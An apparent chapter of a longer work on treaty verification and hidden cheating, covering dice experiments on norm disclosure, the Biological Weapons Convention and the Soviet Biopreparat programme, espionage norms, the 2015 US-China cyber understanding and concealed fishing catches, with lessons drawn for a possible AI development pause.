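In 1968 the German sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued that a society's norms would collapse if its members knew about every offence. People obey a rule partly because they believe that most others do, and they can believe this because most violations stay unseen. If every offence became public, hardly anybody would seem to keep the rule. The authorities would also have to punish so many people that punishment would lose its force, since someone whose neighbours have all paid the same fine feels little shame. On this view, inspectors who found every violation could destroy the agreement they were meant to protect, and governments that have concealed other states' violations may sometimes have protected a treaty by doing so.

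Popitz's argument works only if people underestimate how much others cheat and cheat more once they learn the truth. Rauhut tested this with dice in 2013. Participants rolled a die in private and earned money according to the number they reported, so they could lie without risk. They also guessed how many others had lied, and some then learned about the others' lies before reporting again. Those who had guessed too low went on to lie more than twice as much as people who received no information, and those who had guessed too high lied less than half as much.

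Disclosure can therefore repair a norm or damage it, depending on what people had assumed. If A believes that B is hiding ten thousand chips, proof that B is hiding only three thousand should reassure A. The same proof would alarm a government that had believed B's declarations. The danger Popitz described, that disclosure damages a norm, is therefore smaller in an agreement whose members all expect some secret cheating than in a society that believes it is law-abiding.

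People who learn that others cheat may cheat more because they now expect to get away with it, or because they obey only as long as others do. Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut (2015), in *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, separated these explanations by removing any threat of punishment. Their 466 participants earned money according to the number they said they had rolled on a die. Those who learned about others' cheating still cheated more, so expecting to get away with it cannot be the whole explanation. Seeing somebody break one norm may also make people less careful about a different one. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (2024) examines when this happens, using laboratory experiments and evidence from workplaces.

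The dice games are an imperfect model of treaties. A liar in these games takes money from the experimenter, so other participants who learn about the lying have lost nothing and have nobody to retaliate against. A government that discovers a rival's hidden programme has been harmed by it and can retaliate. The effects in the dice experiments add to the strategic reasons for cheating in A and B's game.

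### From students to governments

Participants in the experiments by Fudenberg and colleagues earned $22 on average for about 90 minutes, including $10 for turning up, and took 1.3 seconds over a typical decision. The students cooperated in 49 percent of rounds, but that rate should not be used to predict how often governments with the same payoffs would cooperate. Differences between versions of a game are more trustworthy, because experimenters can change one feature and hold the rest fixed, which historians of arms control cannot do.

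The students also had about eleven matches to learn from, and Aoyagi and colleagues showed their participants the full record of choices and signals after each one. Even so, in Fudenberg's 5-point and 8-point games, 9 and 16 percent of players, respectively, defected in more than 85 percent of all rounds, although constant defectors earned less than the rest. These players hardly ever tried cooperating, so they never found out that it paid better. Governments will probably get only one match, and a state that enters it convinced that its rivals always cheat could cheat throughout and never see evidence that it was wrong.

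The laboratory errors were random, and players knew how common they were but could not change them. A state with a secret programme, by contrast, tries to make detection less likely and can pass off a violation as a clerical mistake. Some of Fudenberg's participants reported a similar tactic of cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping that their partner would blame the computer, but too few did so to show up in the estimates.

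None of these games allowed a breakout. A student in the 8-point game who let one too many defections pass lost 27 cents and could retaliate in the next round. Governments could safely show the same patience only toward programmes too small for a breakout.

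## The Biological Weapons Convention

In most of the laboratory games, players got a fairly reliable signal when a partner defected. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ and toxin weapons, get no such signal, and the treaty gave no one the job of checking compliance. The Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, violated it for about the first twenty years, yet no member has ever left.

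### A treaty without inspectors

Until the late 1960s, diplomats dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. Britain then proposed a separate ban on biological weapons. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the Soviet Union objected that a separate ban might speed up the chemical arms race. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons whatever other countries did, and three months later the country gave up toxin weapons too. The Soviet Union dropped its objection in March 1971.

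The United States accepted a treaty without verification partly because it had concluded that germ weapons lacked military value, and because it could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. A government paper from the mid-1970s, in the State Department's published records, explains that the amount of verification a treaty needs should depend on how useful the weapons are and how much a violation would endanger American security. The paper called the convention's measures minimal.

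Haste also played a part. Sims (2001) argues in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC* that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted almost any convention finished quickly so that they could conclude the SALT talks on nuclear missiles. In the summer of 1971, American and Soviet negotiators cut much of Britain's draft, including an explicit ban on using the weapons, all limits on research and a role for the UN Secretary-General in investigating alleged breaches. When the two governments presented their text in August, no other Western state would co-sponsor it. Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands agreed to do so only after seven weeks of revisions.

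A member that suspects another can consult it under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, so the United States and the Soviet Union could each protect themselves and their allies. Sweden led a failed attempt to exempt fact-finding from the veto.

Each government therefore vouched for its own compliance. In a 1975 memorandum to President Gerald Ford, the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, forwarded a plan under which every federal agency would certify to the president that it had complied with the convention, and the president would then declare that the country had complied.

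### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme lacked direction, and one of its scientists later claimed that the military had considered closing it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes its revival mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for Soviet biology, which lagged far behind the West's. He argued that genetic engineering would lead to new weapons. General Yefim Smirnov ran the old programme and wanted to save it. They won the argument sometime between 1969 and 1971, so the Soviet Union had already committed to a new programme when it signed the convention in April 1972.

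Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise, did much of the work. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, including institutes of the Academy of Sciences, and developed weapons against people, livestock and crops. A factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was ready to make anthrax by the ton. Zilinskas calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated in the world. Officials classified it more highly than the nuclear programme because biological weapons, unlike nuclear ones, were illegal.

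In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Americans did not believe this, because defectors' reports suggested that the victims had inhaled the spores. By 1981 the United States had raised the matter three times under Article V without success. Sims points out that it could also have called a meeting of all the members, a procedure they had agreed on in 1980, but did not. The Soviet Union closed the plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk.

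Proof came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the system. President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, five weeks later and did not mention it. The two had the future of Germany to discuss, and Gorbachev's hold on power was weakening.

*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published Kremlin papers that show how Soviet officials prepared for the questions they expected. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict what Moscow had always claimed, and the ministry backed down the next day. In May the British and American ambassadors protested privately. Lev Zaikov,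 who oversaw the arms industry, then wrote Gorbachev an account so selective that Hoffman thinks officials were deceiving even their own president. If so, even a sincere denial from a national leader is weak evidence of compliance. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured the US secretary of state that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, ordered an end to the offensive programme and admitted that it had broken the convention.

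Pasechnik defected seventeen years after the signing. If the yearly chance of detection had been one in nine, as in A and B's game, a programme would have had about a 13.5 percent chance of staying hidden that long. The real yearly chance of detection was probably lower, though one case cannot establish it. An accident and a defection exposed the programme, and neither resulted from the treaty.

### What Soviet officials believed about the Americans

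Zilinskas and a colleague, Milton Leitenberg, interviewed scientists who had worked in the secret laboratories. All of them had sat through briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said the United States was still developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude. The General Staff relied on military intelligence, which routinely exaggerated American strength, and staff officers had no good way to dispute what they read. The heads of the intelligence services saw the raw reports, so Zilinskas thinks they must have known that the American programme had closed. This is an inference, because the documents on the Soviet decision remain secret and none of the scientists had the clearance to know how the leadership had reached it.

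The suspicion had some basis. The United States had a large programme until 1969, and a Soviet decree of 1967 had called for preparations to match it. In 1970 an American army journal ran an article on germ weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union such an article would normally have had official approval, so Soviet officers may well have assumed this one did. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial.

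American intelligence also encouraged the belief. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) recounts how a Soviet general who secretly worked for the Americans fed Moscow false reports that a hidden US programme had survived Nixon's decision. The Soviet leadership stepped up its own work in January 1973, at about the time it received the reports. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the programme also suggests that such stories spurred Soviet research, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). But if the reports arrived around 1973, they came too late to explain Moscow's decision to build the new programme, which it had made by 1971.

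The belief probably mattered most as an argument for the programme. Smirnov could use it to answer officers who thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons pointless, and it gave the scientists a patriotic reason to carry on. The programme might have gone ahead without it. Ovchinnikov reportedly remarked that the Central Committee would rather pay for one weapon than for ten drugs.

The Soviet Union seems to have cheated partly because it expected the United States to cheat, as a player in the repeated game would, although the United States had stopped. The convention had no means of correcting this mistaken belief, and one guided tour did not correct it. Despite its suspicion, Moscow neither left the convention nor lodged a complaint. Either step would have drawn attention to its own laboratories.

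### Two attempts to add inspections

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open sites to one another under what is known as the trilateral process. Western teams visited civilian institutes in Russia, and Russian teams visited American and British sites. Russia kept foreigners out of its military institutes, where much of the weapons work had taken place, and by about 1996 the visits had petered out. The military institutes were still closed to foreigners twenty years later, when Zilinskas wrote, and senior Russian officials had gone back to claiming that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

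The other attempt involved all the members. They had exchanged information about their biodefence programmes and high-security laboratories every year since 1986. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol that would add compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. Around 50 governments took part regularly. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)*, visits had to be intrusive enough to give members some confidence, but drug companies wanted to keep their processes secret. In 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, produced a 210-page compromise.

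The United States rejected the draft verification protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence and business secrets. A few weeks earlier, Sims had defended the draft by citing testimony from Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, an American expert. She said that it protected confidential information better than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had already joined, and that many of its weaknesses existed because Washington had asked for them. The two positions are compatible, because a text weakened to protect secrets was bound to be worse at finding cheats. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off. Daley also blames disputes over export controls for the failure.

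Sims counted about 40 to 50 states that were ready for a protocol and urged them to sign one without the Americans if necessary. They did not sign one, the talks ended, and the review conference that December broke up without agreement.

### Why nobody left

The parties may have stayed in the treaty because the weapons were not worth leaving for. This explanation fits the United States, which had judged them of little use before there was a treaty, better than the Soviet Union, which spent twenty years building them. Even so, Zilinskas finds it hard to say what the Soviet weapons were for. The Soviets made no germ weapons for the battlefield, and the scientists could offer only educated guesses about other uses, such as spreading disease among the survivors of a nuclear war or attacking China's much larger population. Weapons like that might be worth making in secret but not worth an open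 break with the West. They also did not upset the nuclear balance, so Washington could protest quietly when it learned about them.

Judgments of a weapon's military value can change quickly, however. Soviet officers who had seen little point in germ weapons in the late 1960s were funding a vast programme a few years later, because biologists had learned to manipulate genes. Governments that agreed to limit AI would have to expect similar changes, probably more often.

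The stigma attached to germ weapons is another reason to stay, since a country that withdrew would be announcing that it wanted them. Cross (2021) describes the norm against using them as nearly universal, with only ten countries then outside the treaty. The stigma is older than the treaty. In 1938 the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, boasted that the country was ready to use bacteriological weapons against an aggressor. This dismayed the leadership, which wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had them. But a state can avoid the stigma by hiding its weapons. The stigma did not stop Biopreparat, and in 1990 it gave Yazov a reason to oppose even a partial admission.

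Staying in the treaty also demanded little of its members. For decades the convention had no staff of its own, and at the 1991 review conference the members could not agree to pay for a two-person office. The United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that they meet for three days a year under the programme they adopted in 2022. Membership also gave the Soviet Union cover and helped to keep its rivals disarmed, at no risk of inspection. Of all the explanations, this one fits the Soviet case best. It means that the treaty lasted partly because of the weakness that let the Soviet Union cheat. When inspections would have demanded more of members, Russia refused to open its military institutes, the United States rejected the protocol, and both stayed in the treaty as it was.

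The last explanation is that American compliance never depended on Soviet compliance. Nixon had renounced germ weapons unconditionally before the ban, and Washington had no wish to rebuild them after Sverdlovsk or after Pasechnik. In A and B's payoff table, complying would have been the better choice for the United States whatever the other side did. The United States therefore had no reason to leave, but it also had no credible threat to resume, so its restraint could not deter anyone from cheating. Soviet officials, to judge from the KGB briefings, thought in terms of matching their rival. The ban did not restrain the Soviet Union, which still wanted the weapons.

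The convention had some use, whether or not its survival counts as success. It gave the British and American ambassadors a legal basis for their protest in 1990, and it made the biological weapons program that Yeltsin admitted to in 1992 a breach of international law.

Few of these conditions would hold for a pause in AI development. Both governments would highly value the technology, there is no stigma on wanting it, and neither would likely hold back for long if it believed the other was racing.

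### The convention in December 2026

The convention now has 189 members, and the United States still accuses some of them of breaking it. In a 2005 report the State Department named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. The Arms Control Association noted at the time that this was more states than the report listed under any other treaty. The US State Department (2025) has findings on China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, four of the same six. It assesses that North Korea has "a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme (quoted in Radio Free Asia, *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program*, 2025). Since 2021 it has reached a similar conclusion about Russia. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the department was concerned about Chinese military research on toxins, some of it using AI, and about China's failure to disclose details of its past weapons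 work.

These accusations have had little effect on the treaty. Russia has made its own, and in 2022 it became the first member to complain to the Security Council under Article VI, about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. The Council declined to investigate.

Members did agree at the 2022 review conference to discuss verification again, for the first time in two decades, in a working group that also covers six other topics. Dando and Whitby (2025) thought the treaty was unlikely to be strengthened quickly, and that effective verification would need declarations, visits and inspections like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The working group met for the ninth time in August 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), delegates made progress on a body to review new science but remained divided over controls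 on exports of biological materials and technology. They had five negotiating days left to finish their report, and the last session is due to open in Geneva on 7 December. The next review conference, in 2027, will decide what to do with the group's recommendations.

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system", a statement Fluegel (2025) called unexpected. It appeared to reverse more than twenty years of American opposition to verification. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* observed in January 2026 that Trump had spent less than two minutes on the subject and that neither the White House nor the State Department had released a plan.

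AI could help search declarations, trade records and scientific papers for signs of secret work. It would not solve the problem of access, because the treaty does not require members to let anyone into their laboratories. Members have agreed to supply information regularly only through a yearly exchange that began in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union left Biopreparat's weapons work out of its submissions.

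## Espionage and the limits states place on it

Western governments got their proof about Biopreparat through their intelligence services. Spying is unusual in that all states condemn it and nearly all do it. Most countries make it a crime on their own soil, but no general treaty bans it in peacetime, and every government expects the others to do it. The limits that have lasted apply to how states spy and how they respond when they catch someone.

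### A crime at home and a policy abroad

Lawyers disagree about whether peacetime spying breaks international law. *Tolerance of International Espionage* (Baker, 2003) concludes that the law neither endorses nor prohibits it. Some scholars argue that spies violate the territory of the state they enter. Others reply that states have always spied, and that long practice can make law. But a practice may not count as law if the people who follow it regard it as wrong. Another defence of spying rests on the right of self-defence, since a state cannot prepare for an attack it does not see coming. In 1962, for example, informants reported that Soviet missile parts were arriving in Cuban ports, and American spy planes then found the launch sites.

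Christopher Baker thinks states tolerate spying because it helps them cooperate. A host country often knows inspection dates in advance and can work out when satellites will pass over. India used satellite schedules to hide its preparations for nuclear tests in the late 1990s. Neither inspectors nor satellites can show what a government intends. A leader whose legislature will accept only weak inspections may therefore still sign a treaty and rely on spies to find what the inspections miss.

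This is plausible but hard to test, and one of Baker's main examples is a failure. By Baker's account, North Korea revealed a secret nuclear weapons programme in 2002, eight years after agreeing to freeze such work, and better spying might have exposed it sooner. The argument also covers only spying that could help check a treaty, such as stealing a rival's missile plans, and not the theft of a car maker's designs. According to Michigan Law, the law professor Steven Ratner draws a similar line, noting that international law explicitly allows some spying, such as checking that others obey a treaty, and does not ban the routine kind.

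### What happens to spies who are caught

Intelligence officers work for a spy service and recruit agents to hand over secrets. Mulligan (2026), drawing on experience as a CIA officer, writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that the best outcome for a caught officer is expulsion, while for a caught agent it is prison. Many officers pose as diplomats, so the host country cannot prosecute them.

When one government expels diplomats, the other usually expels some in return. In March 2018 Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats over the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Russia denied responsibility, expelled 23 British diplomats and closed the British Council's operations in Russia. The United States expelled 60 Russians, and Russia expelled 60 Americans. A response of roughly the same size lets a government punish the other side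 without escalating the dispute. Both usually stop after a round or two, presumably because each wants to keep the rest of its embassy staff.

Governments also exchange prisoners. In February 1962 the United States gave up Rudolf Abel, a Soviet intelligence officer, for Francis Gary Powers, whose spy plane the Soviet Union had shot down. Skripal was freed in a similar deal in July 2010, when Russia released four prisoners in return for ten of its agents who had been living in the United States, most under false names. Such deals work only if people expect a freed spy to be left alone. That may be why more than twenty governments expelled Russian diplomats after the attack on Skripal, a response usually limited to the two countries involved.

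States can also use expulsion offensively. A CIA history of its Moscow operations describes how the KGB sent false volunteers to American officers, partly to learn the CIA's methods and partly to identify the officers and expel them.

### The CIA and the KGB

According to Cold War lore, the CIA and the KGB did not kill each other's officers. The evidence is mainly incidents that retired officers described to journalists in the late 1990s, and it suggests caution more than a formal pact.

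In December 1975 gunmen murdered Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens. The Moscow Times' *For 20 Years, CIA-KGB Talked Via Back Channels* reports that the CIA's director sent officers to Vienna to find out whether the KGB was involved. One anonymous source said the officers made clear that the CIA would not stand for it, which angered the senior KGB officer present. A terrorist group had carried out the killing.

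The clearest sign of deterrence comes from Beirut. According to the Los Angeles Times' *An Extraordinary Link for Archenemies in Spying*, the KGB planned in the late 1970s to have local radicals kidnap a CIA officer there. The KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, cancelled the plan at the last minute because he feared a war of attrition with the CIA. The story appears to rest on the account of Oleg Kalugin, the KGB general who devised the plan.

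The CIA and the KGB also had a secret line of communication, called the Gavrilov channel after a Russian poet. The Intercept's *The CIA Had a Rule Against Meeting the KGB Alone* (2018) reports that the KGB proposed it to the CIA's Moscow station chief in 1983, while the Los Angeles Times says the CIA took the first steps. Neither service let an officer attend meetings alone, for fear that a traitor would use them to hand over secrets.

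The channel helped clear up false alarms. When KGB officers vanished, their colleagues sometimes suspected that the CIA had drugged and kidnapped them. CIA officers would reply that the missing person was well, free to move about and in another country, which meant that the person had defected. In 1991 Leonid Nikitenko, a senior KGB officer who had taken part in the meetings, died suddenly in Brazil. The KGB asked the CIA for help, and the CIA established that he had died of a heart attack. Leonid Shebarshin, who had run the KGB's foreign intelligence, said he believed the CIA and was grateful.

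Named officers from both sides describe the meetings, so there is little doubt that they took place. Their accounts of why each side held back are weaker evidence, since the former KGB officers gave their interviews partly to show that they had acted professionally. The channel also had limits. After militants kidnapped William Buckley, the CIA's Beirut station chief, in 1984, the KGB gave little help. The KGB had not taken part in the kidnapping, but Kalugin was convinced that Soviet intelligence had bought the transcripts of Buckley's interrogation.

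These limits did not protect agents. The Soviet general Dmitri Polyakov, who had passed Moscow false reports about American germ weapons, also gave the CIA enough documents to fill 25 file drawers. The journalist Erin Blakemore writes that Moscow recalled Polyakov in 1980, when the CIA knew the Soviets were arresting and killing its sources. The Soviet Union executed him in 1988.

### How satellites became treaty monitors

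Satellite reconnaissance went from a grievance to a protected activity. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to ban reconnaissance satellites and, according to a declassified CIA *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*, raised the idea at the United Nations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space*, from 1963, reports that the Americans compared a satellite to a ship watching the coast from the high seas, while the Soviets called its work espionage.

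The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, which draws on declassified files, quotes an American record of the 1970 arms talks that describes the Soviets' "desire to protect their own satellite capability". The record also refers to an implied understanding that neither side would interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide its weapons from it.

The two governments put this in writing on 26 May 1972. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited defences against missiles, and the *Interim Agreement* froze the number of missile launchers. In both, each side agreed to use its own "national technical means of verification", a euphemism that mainly covered satellites, to check compliance. Each also agreed not to interfere with the other side's means or deliberately conceal things from them.

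The ban on concealment made cheating harder to hide. If the Soviet Union had put a roof over a missile field, the Americans could have complained about the roof even though they could not see what was beneath it. The rule had a gap, because it did not require either side to change its existing building practices. The American delegation declared that it considered the rule particularly important for submarine yards, but this unilateral statement did not bind the Soviets. Either side could take complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission, whose tasks included handling questions of accidental interference with monitoring.

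The men who ran the American satellites were less confident in them than the negotiators were. They calculated that, in a worst case, checking the agreements would take six launches a year of each of the two main photographic satellites instead of four. One officer wanted a colleague on the negotiating team to "temper the optimism" about what the satellites could do.

A stricter treaty could get in the way of satellite monitoring. American negotiators had considered banning tests of missiles that release several warheads, but the monitoring satellites also released several capsules of film. Colonel Lew Allen reported that nothing an observer could measure, such as weight, propulsion or the time of release, would reliably distinguish the warheads from the capsules. The 1972 agreements limited launchers but not the number of warheads.

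Moscow never accepted the principle behind the arrangement. *Observation or Espionage*, a 1974 internal memorandum of the National Reconnaissance Office, argued that the Soviets had tacitly agreed to "observation satellites" while still insisting that "space espionage" was illegal. The protection did not require the two sides to agree on this, because each had satellites that the other could attack.

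The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984) relayed press reports that since 1983 the Soviet Union had been jamming the American satellites that monitored its missile tests. This is weak evidence of a breach, because the foundation was a conservative think tank and cited unnamed officials. The ABM Treaty remained in force.

### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

Most limits on spying have produced no figures for judging whether they worked. The nearest thing to a measured test is the understanding that presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015. Neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of business secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies", as quoted in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. The understanding did not cover ordinary spying by one government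 on another. Roll Call's *U.S., China Reach “Understanding” on Economic Cyber Espionage* (2015) noted that this could include that year's theft of data on more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office.

The figures come from the American security company FireEye. For *Redline Drawn* (2016), it reviewed 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. It had identified 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives monthly counts for the start and end of the decline.

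| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | An American security firm publicly blames a Chinese army unit for years of commercial theft |
| April 2014 | More than 70 break-ins in the month |
| May 2014 | The United States indicts five Chinese officers |
| Mid-2014 | The count starts to fall |
| April 2015 | Obama authorises sanctions on foreign hackers |
| September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the understanding |
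| May 2016 | Fewer than five break-ins in the month |

The counts fell by more than 90 percent, but the fall began more than a year before the understanding, so a simple before-and-after comparison would give the understanding too much credit. NDTV reported that the fall was steepest in the summer before the two presidents met. FireEye thought China might have held its hackers back then to avoid embarrassment during Xi's visit.

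FireEye offered several other explanations. Xi was reorganising the armed forces, bringing their hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. One FireEye manager suggested that this had caused an "administrative lull". Public exposure, the indictments and the threat of sanctions had also made the consequences of being caught more serious. Nobody can separate the effects of these causes, because they overlapped in time and there is no comparable case in which only some of them applied. The understanding may have formalised a change that was already under way.

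FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected, mostly through its own customers and investigations. One group replaced its tools after a report exposed them in 2014, and some of the new ones were designed to avoid detection. Part of the fall may therefore reflect better hiding, though this is unlikely to explain all of it.

Hacking continued. Thirteen groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One of them was inside an American technology company from August 2015 to March 2016, collecting data about navigation software. FireEye pointed out that such data could serve military or commercial ends, and that nobody can tell which without seeing who uses it. Whether a theft broke the understanding depended on the thief's purpose, which a victim could not observe even after catching the thief. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for*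 (2018) calls the result a grey zone.

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise. By 2018 opinion had shifted, though Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's senior cyber diplomat, told Inside Cybersecurity that a US trade report on Chinese practices did not clearly show a violation. That November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement", as The Washington Times (2018) reported.

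Painter also said that the United States had given up nothing to get the commitment. Washington had long maintained that it did not steal secrets to help its own companies, so the understanding required a large change from China but little from the United States. China had more to gain by breaking it, and the United States could not threaten to resume a practice it disowned, so it had to rely mainly on threats of sanctions and prosecutions.

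In 2026 the two governments still accuse each other of hacking. In August US authorities seized internet domains that they said Chinese state hackers had used against critical infrastructure. Beijing denied this and accused the National Security Agency of attacking China's national time service, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Neither accusation concerns commercial theft, so neither alleged operation would breach the understanding.

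In September, China's commerce ministry demanded that the United States stop spying on Chinese companies, after the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, called those in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology legitimate targets for espionage. According to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026), the ministry also accused Washington of blurring the boundary between competition and security. Spying on a company for military reasons would not break the 2015 promise, but an AI laboratory's secrets have both military and commercial value. The promise's distinction between the two kinds of spying is therefore especially hard to apply in the industry that an AI agreement would cover. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reported that Ellis's remarks had raised tensions ahead of a planned meeting between the two countries' leaders.

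### Why limits on methods last

The more durable limits concern acts the injured side can see. A murdered officer or a damaged satellite is hard to overlook, even if finding out who was responsible takes time. The 2015 understanding depended on motives, which are harder to see, and within about three years a senior American official considered it broken.

These limits also do not prohibit spying itself. When a state catches a foreign intelligence officer, it expels the officer, the other state expels one in return, and relations continue. A treaty banning all espionage would turn every such case into a violation that leaders had to punish or excuse, and each government would know that its own spies could cause the next one. The rule that has survived in practice is that states may spy, but should avoid certain methods and respond proportionately when they catch others spying.

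A rule that limits only how states spy does little to reduce the amount of spying, and nobody would sign an AI agreement that limited only how parties cheat. If the danger lies in training a model, rules about how states go about it would not help much. Some of the customs of espionage could still support a ban. Governments could promise not to hide data centres from satellites, agree on the usual penalty for a minor breach, and keep a private channel for asking about suspicious events before they accuse anyone.

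Human spies might also help find secret AI projects, but AI may make spying harder. Mulligan expects cheap cameras and drones run by AI to let security services follow foreign intelligence officers almost continuously. Mulligan still thinks human sources will become more valuable, because AI will also produce convincing forgeries that governments will need insiders to check.

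## Fishing and whaling quotas with concealed catches

Governments seldom learn how much spying they missed. Hidden fishing is easier to measure, because someone has to sell the fish and stocks shrink whether or not anyone reports the catch. In several fisheries, scientists have worked out how much the members of an agreement secretly caught.

### How a quota works

States that share a stock, meaning a population of fish that breeds together, usually manage it through a commission. Scientists estimate its size and advise how much the fleets can take. The governments then agree on a total catch, which is often higher than the scientists advised, and split it into national quotas. Each government polices its own boats and reports their landings to the commission.

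Skippers have many ways to exceed a quota. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* (Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila, 2026) describes boats that mix illegal fish with legal fish, declare their catch as a cheaper species, or transfer it at sea to a refrigerated cargo ship that unloads in a port with few checks. The skipper keeps all the money from the extra fish, while everyone who fishes the stock shares the loss.

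Fines rarely change this. In 2006 Sumaila and colleagues calculated that if the authorities detected one offence in five, fines would have to be 24 times higher to make illegal fishing unprofitable. At more realistic detection rates of one in ten to one in twenty, they would have to be 74 to 173 times higher. A skipper who is caught can pay the fine and keep fishing, whereas a cheat caught in A and B's game lost the whole agreement.

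### Estimating a catch that nobody reported

Most bluefin tuna is traded across a border, so customs records can be used to check the catches that boats declared. Gagern, van den Bergh and Sumaila (2013), in *Trade-Based Estimation of Bluefin Tuna Catches in the Eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean*, collected the records of 25 countries for 2005 to 2011. When an exporter and an importer reported different weights for the same trade, they used the larger one, because both sides have reasons to understate it.

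They then converted the traded weight into the weight of fish caught. About two-thirds of Japan's imports were frozen fillets, so the researchers multiplied traded weight by 1.45 to get whole-fish weight. Many of these tuna had been fattened for months in floating pens, so they reduced that figure to what the fish had weighed when caught. They also assigned each sale to the season when the fish were probably caught and added an allowance for tuna eaten in France, Italy and Spain.

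They concluded that catches had exceeded quotas by 57 percent between 2008 and 2011. This estimate depended mostly on the first step, in which they took the larger of the two customs weights. When they averaged the two weights, the excess fell to 10 percent. When they used only the importers' records, catches came out 4 percent below quota. The commission's scientists believed that overfishing had become negligible after 2007.

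Other fish never pass through customs, so investigators have to start from the boats. Aanes, Nedreaas and Ulvatn (2011), in *Estimation of total retained catch based on frequency of fishing trips*, used records from coastguard inspections in the Barents Sea. They treated the trips with complete paperwork as a random sample and multiplied the average load by the number of trips each vessel made in a year. Satellite tracking and records of transfers at sea helped them count the trips. This average may be too low, because captains with illegal loads have good reason to avoid the coastguard or hide the paperwork. Donlan, Wilcox and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating illegal fishing from enforcement officers*, instead asked fisheries officers in Chile structured questions and obtained estimates of illegal fishing for 20 fisheries, which supply about 70 percent of the country's landings.

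Scientists can also look for hidden catches with a stock model, which tracks how many fish are born, die naturally and are caught. If surveys show the stock falling faster than the reported catch can explain, boats may be taking more than they report. But disease or a run of poor breeding years could produce the same pattern.

Hidden catches can make these models underestimate a stock, and the lower quotas that result can absorb some of the cheating. Suppose a fleet reports 100 tonnes a year from a lake but takes 150, and surveys show that the stock has fallen by a tenth. For simplicity, assume that no fish hatched or died naturally. The scientists conclude that the lake held 1,000 tonnes, when it really held 1,500. They now believe 900 tonnes are left and set the next quota at a tenth of that, or 90 tonnes. The fleet cheats at the same rate and takes 135 tonnes, which is exactly a tenth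 of the 1,350 tonnes really there, so the error in the model has cancelled the effect of the cheating.

The quota stops limiting the catch as intended when the rate of cheating changes. If the fleet begins to take twice its quota of 90 tonnes, it removes 180 tonnes, or 13 percent of the stock. The result is worse if the old cheating is exposed but not stopped. If the scientists correct their estimate of the stock and raise the quota to 135 tonnes, and the fleet keeps exceeding it by the same proportion as before, the catch rises to about 200 tonnes, or 15 percent.

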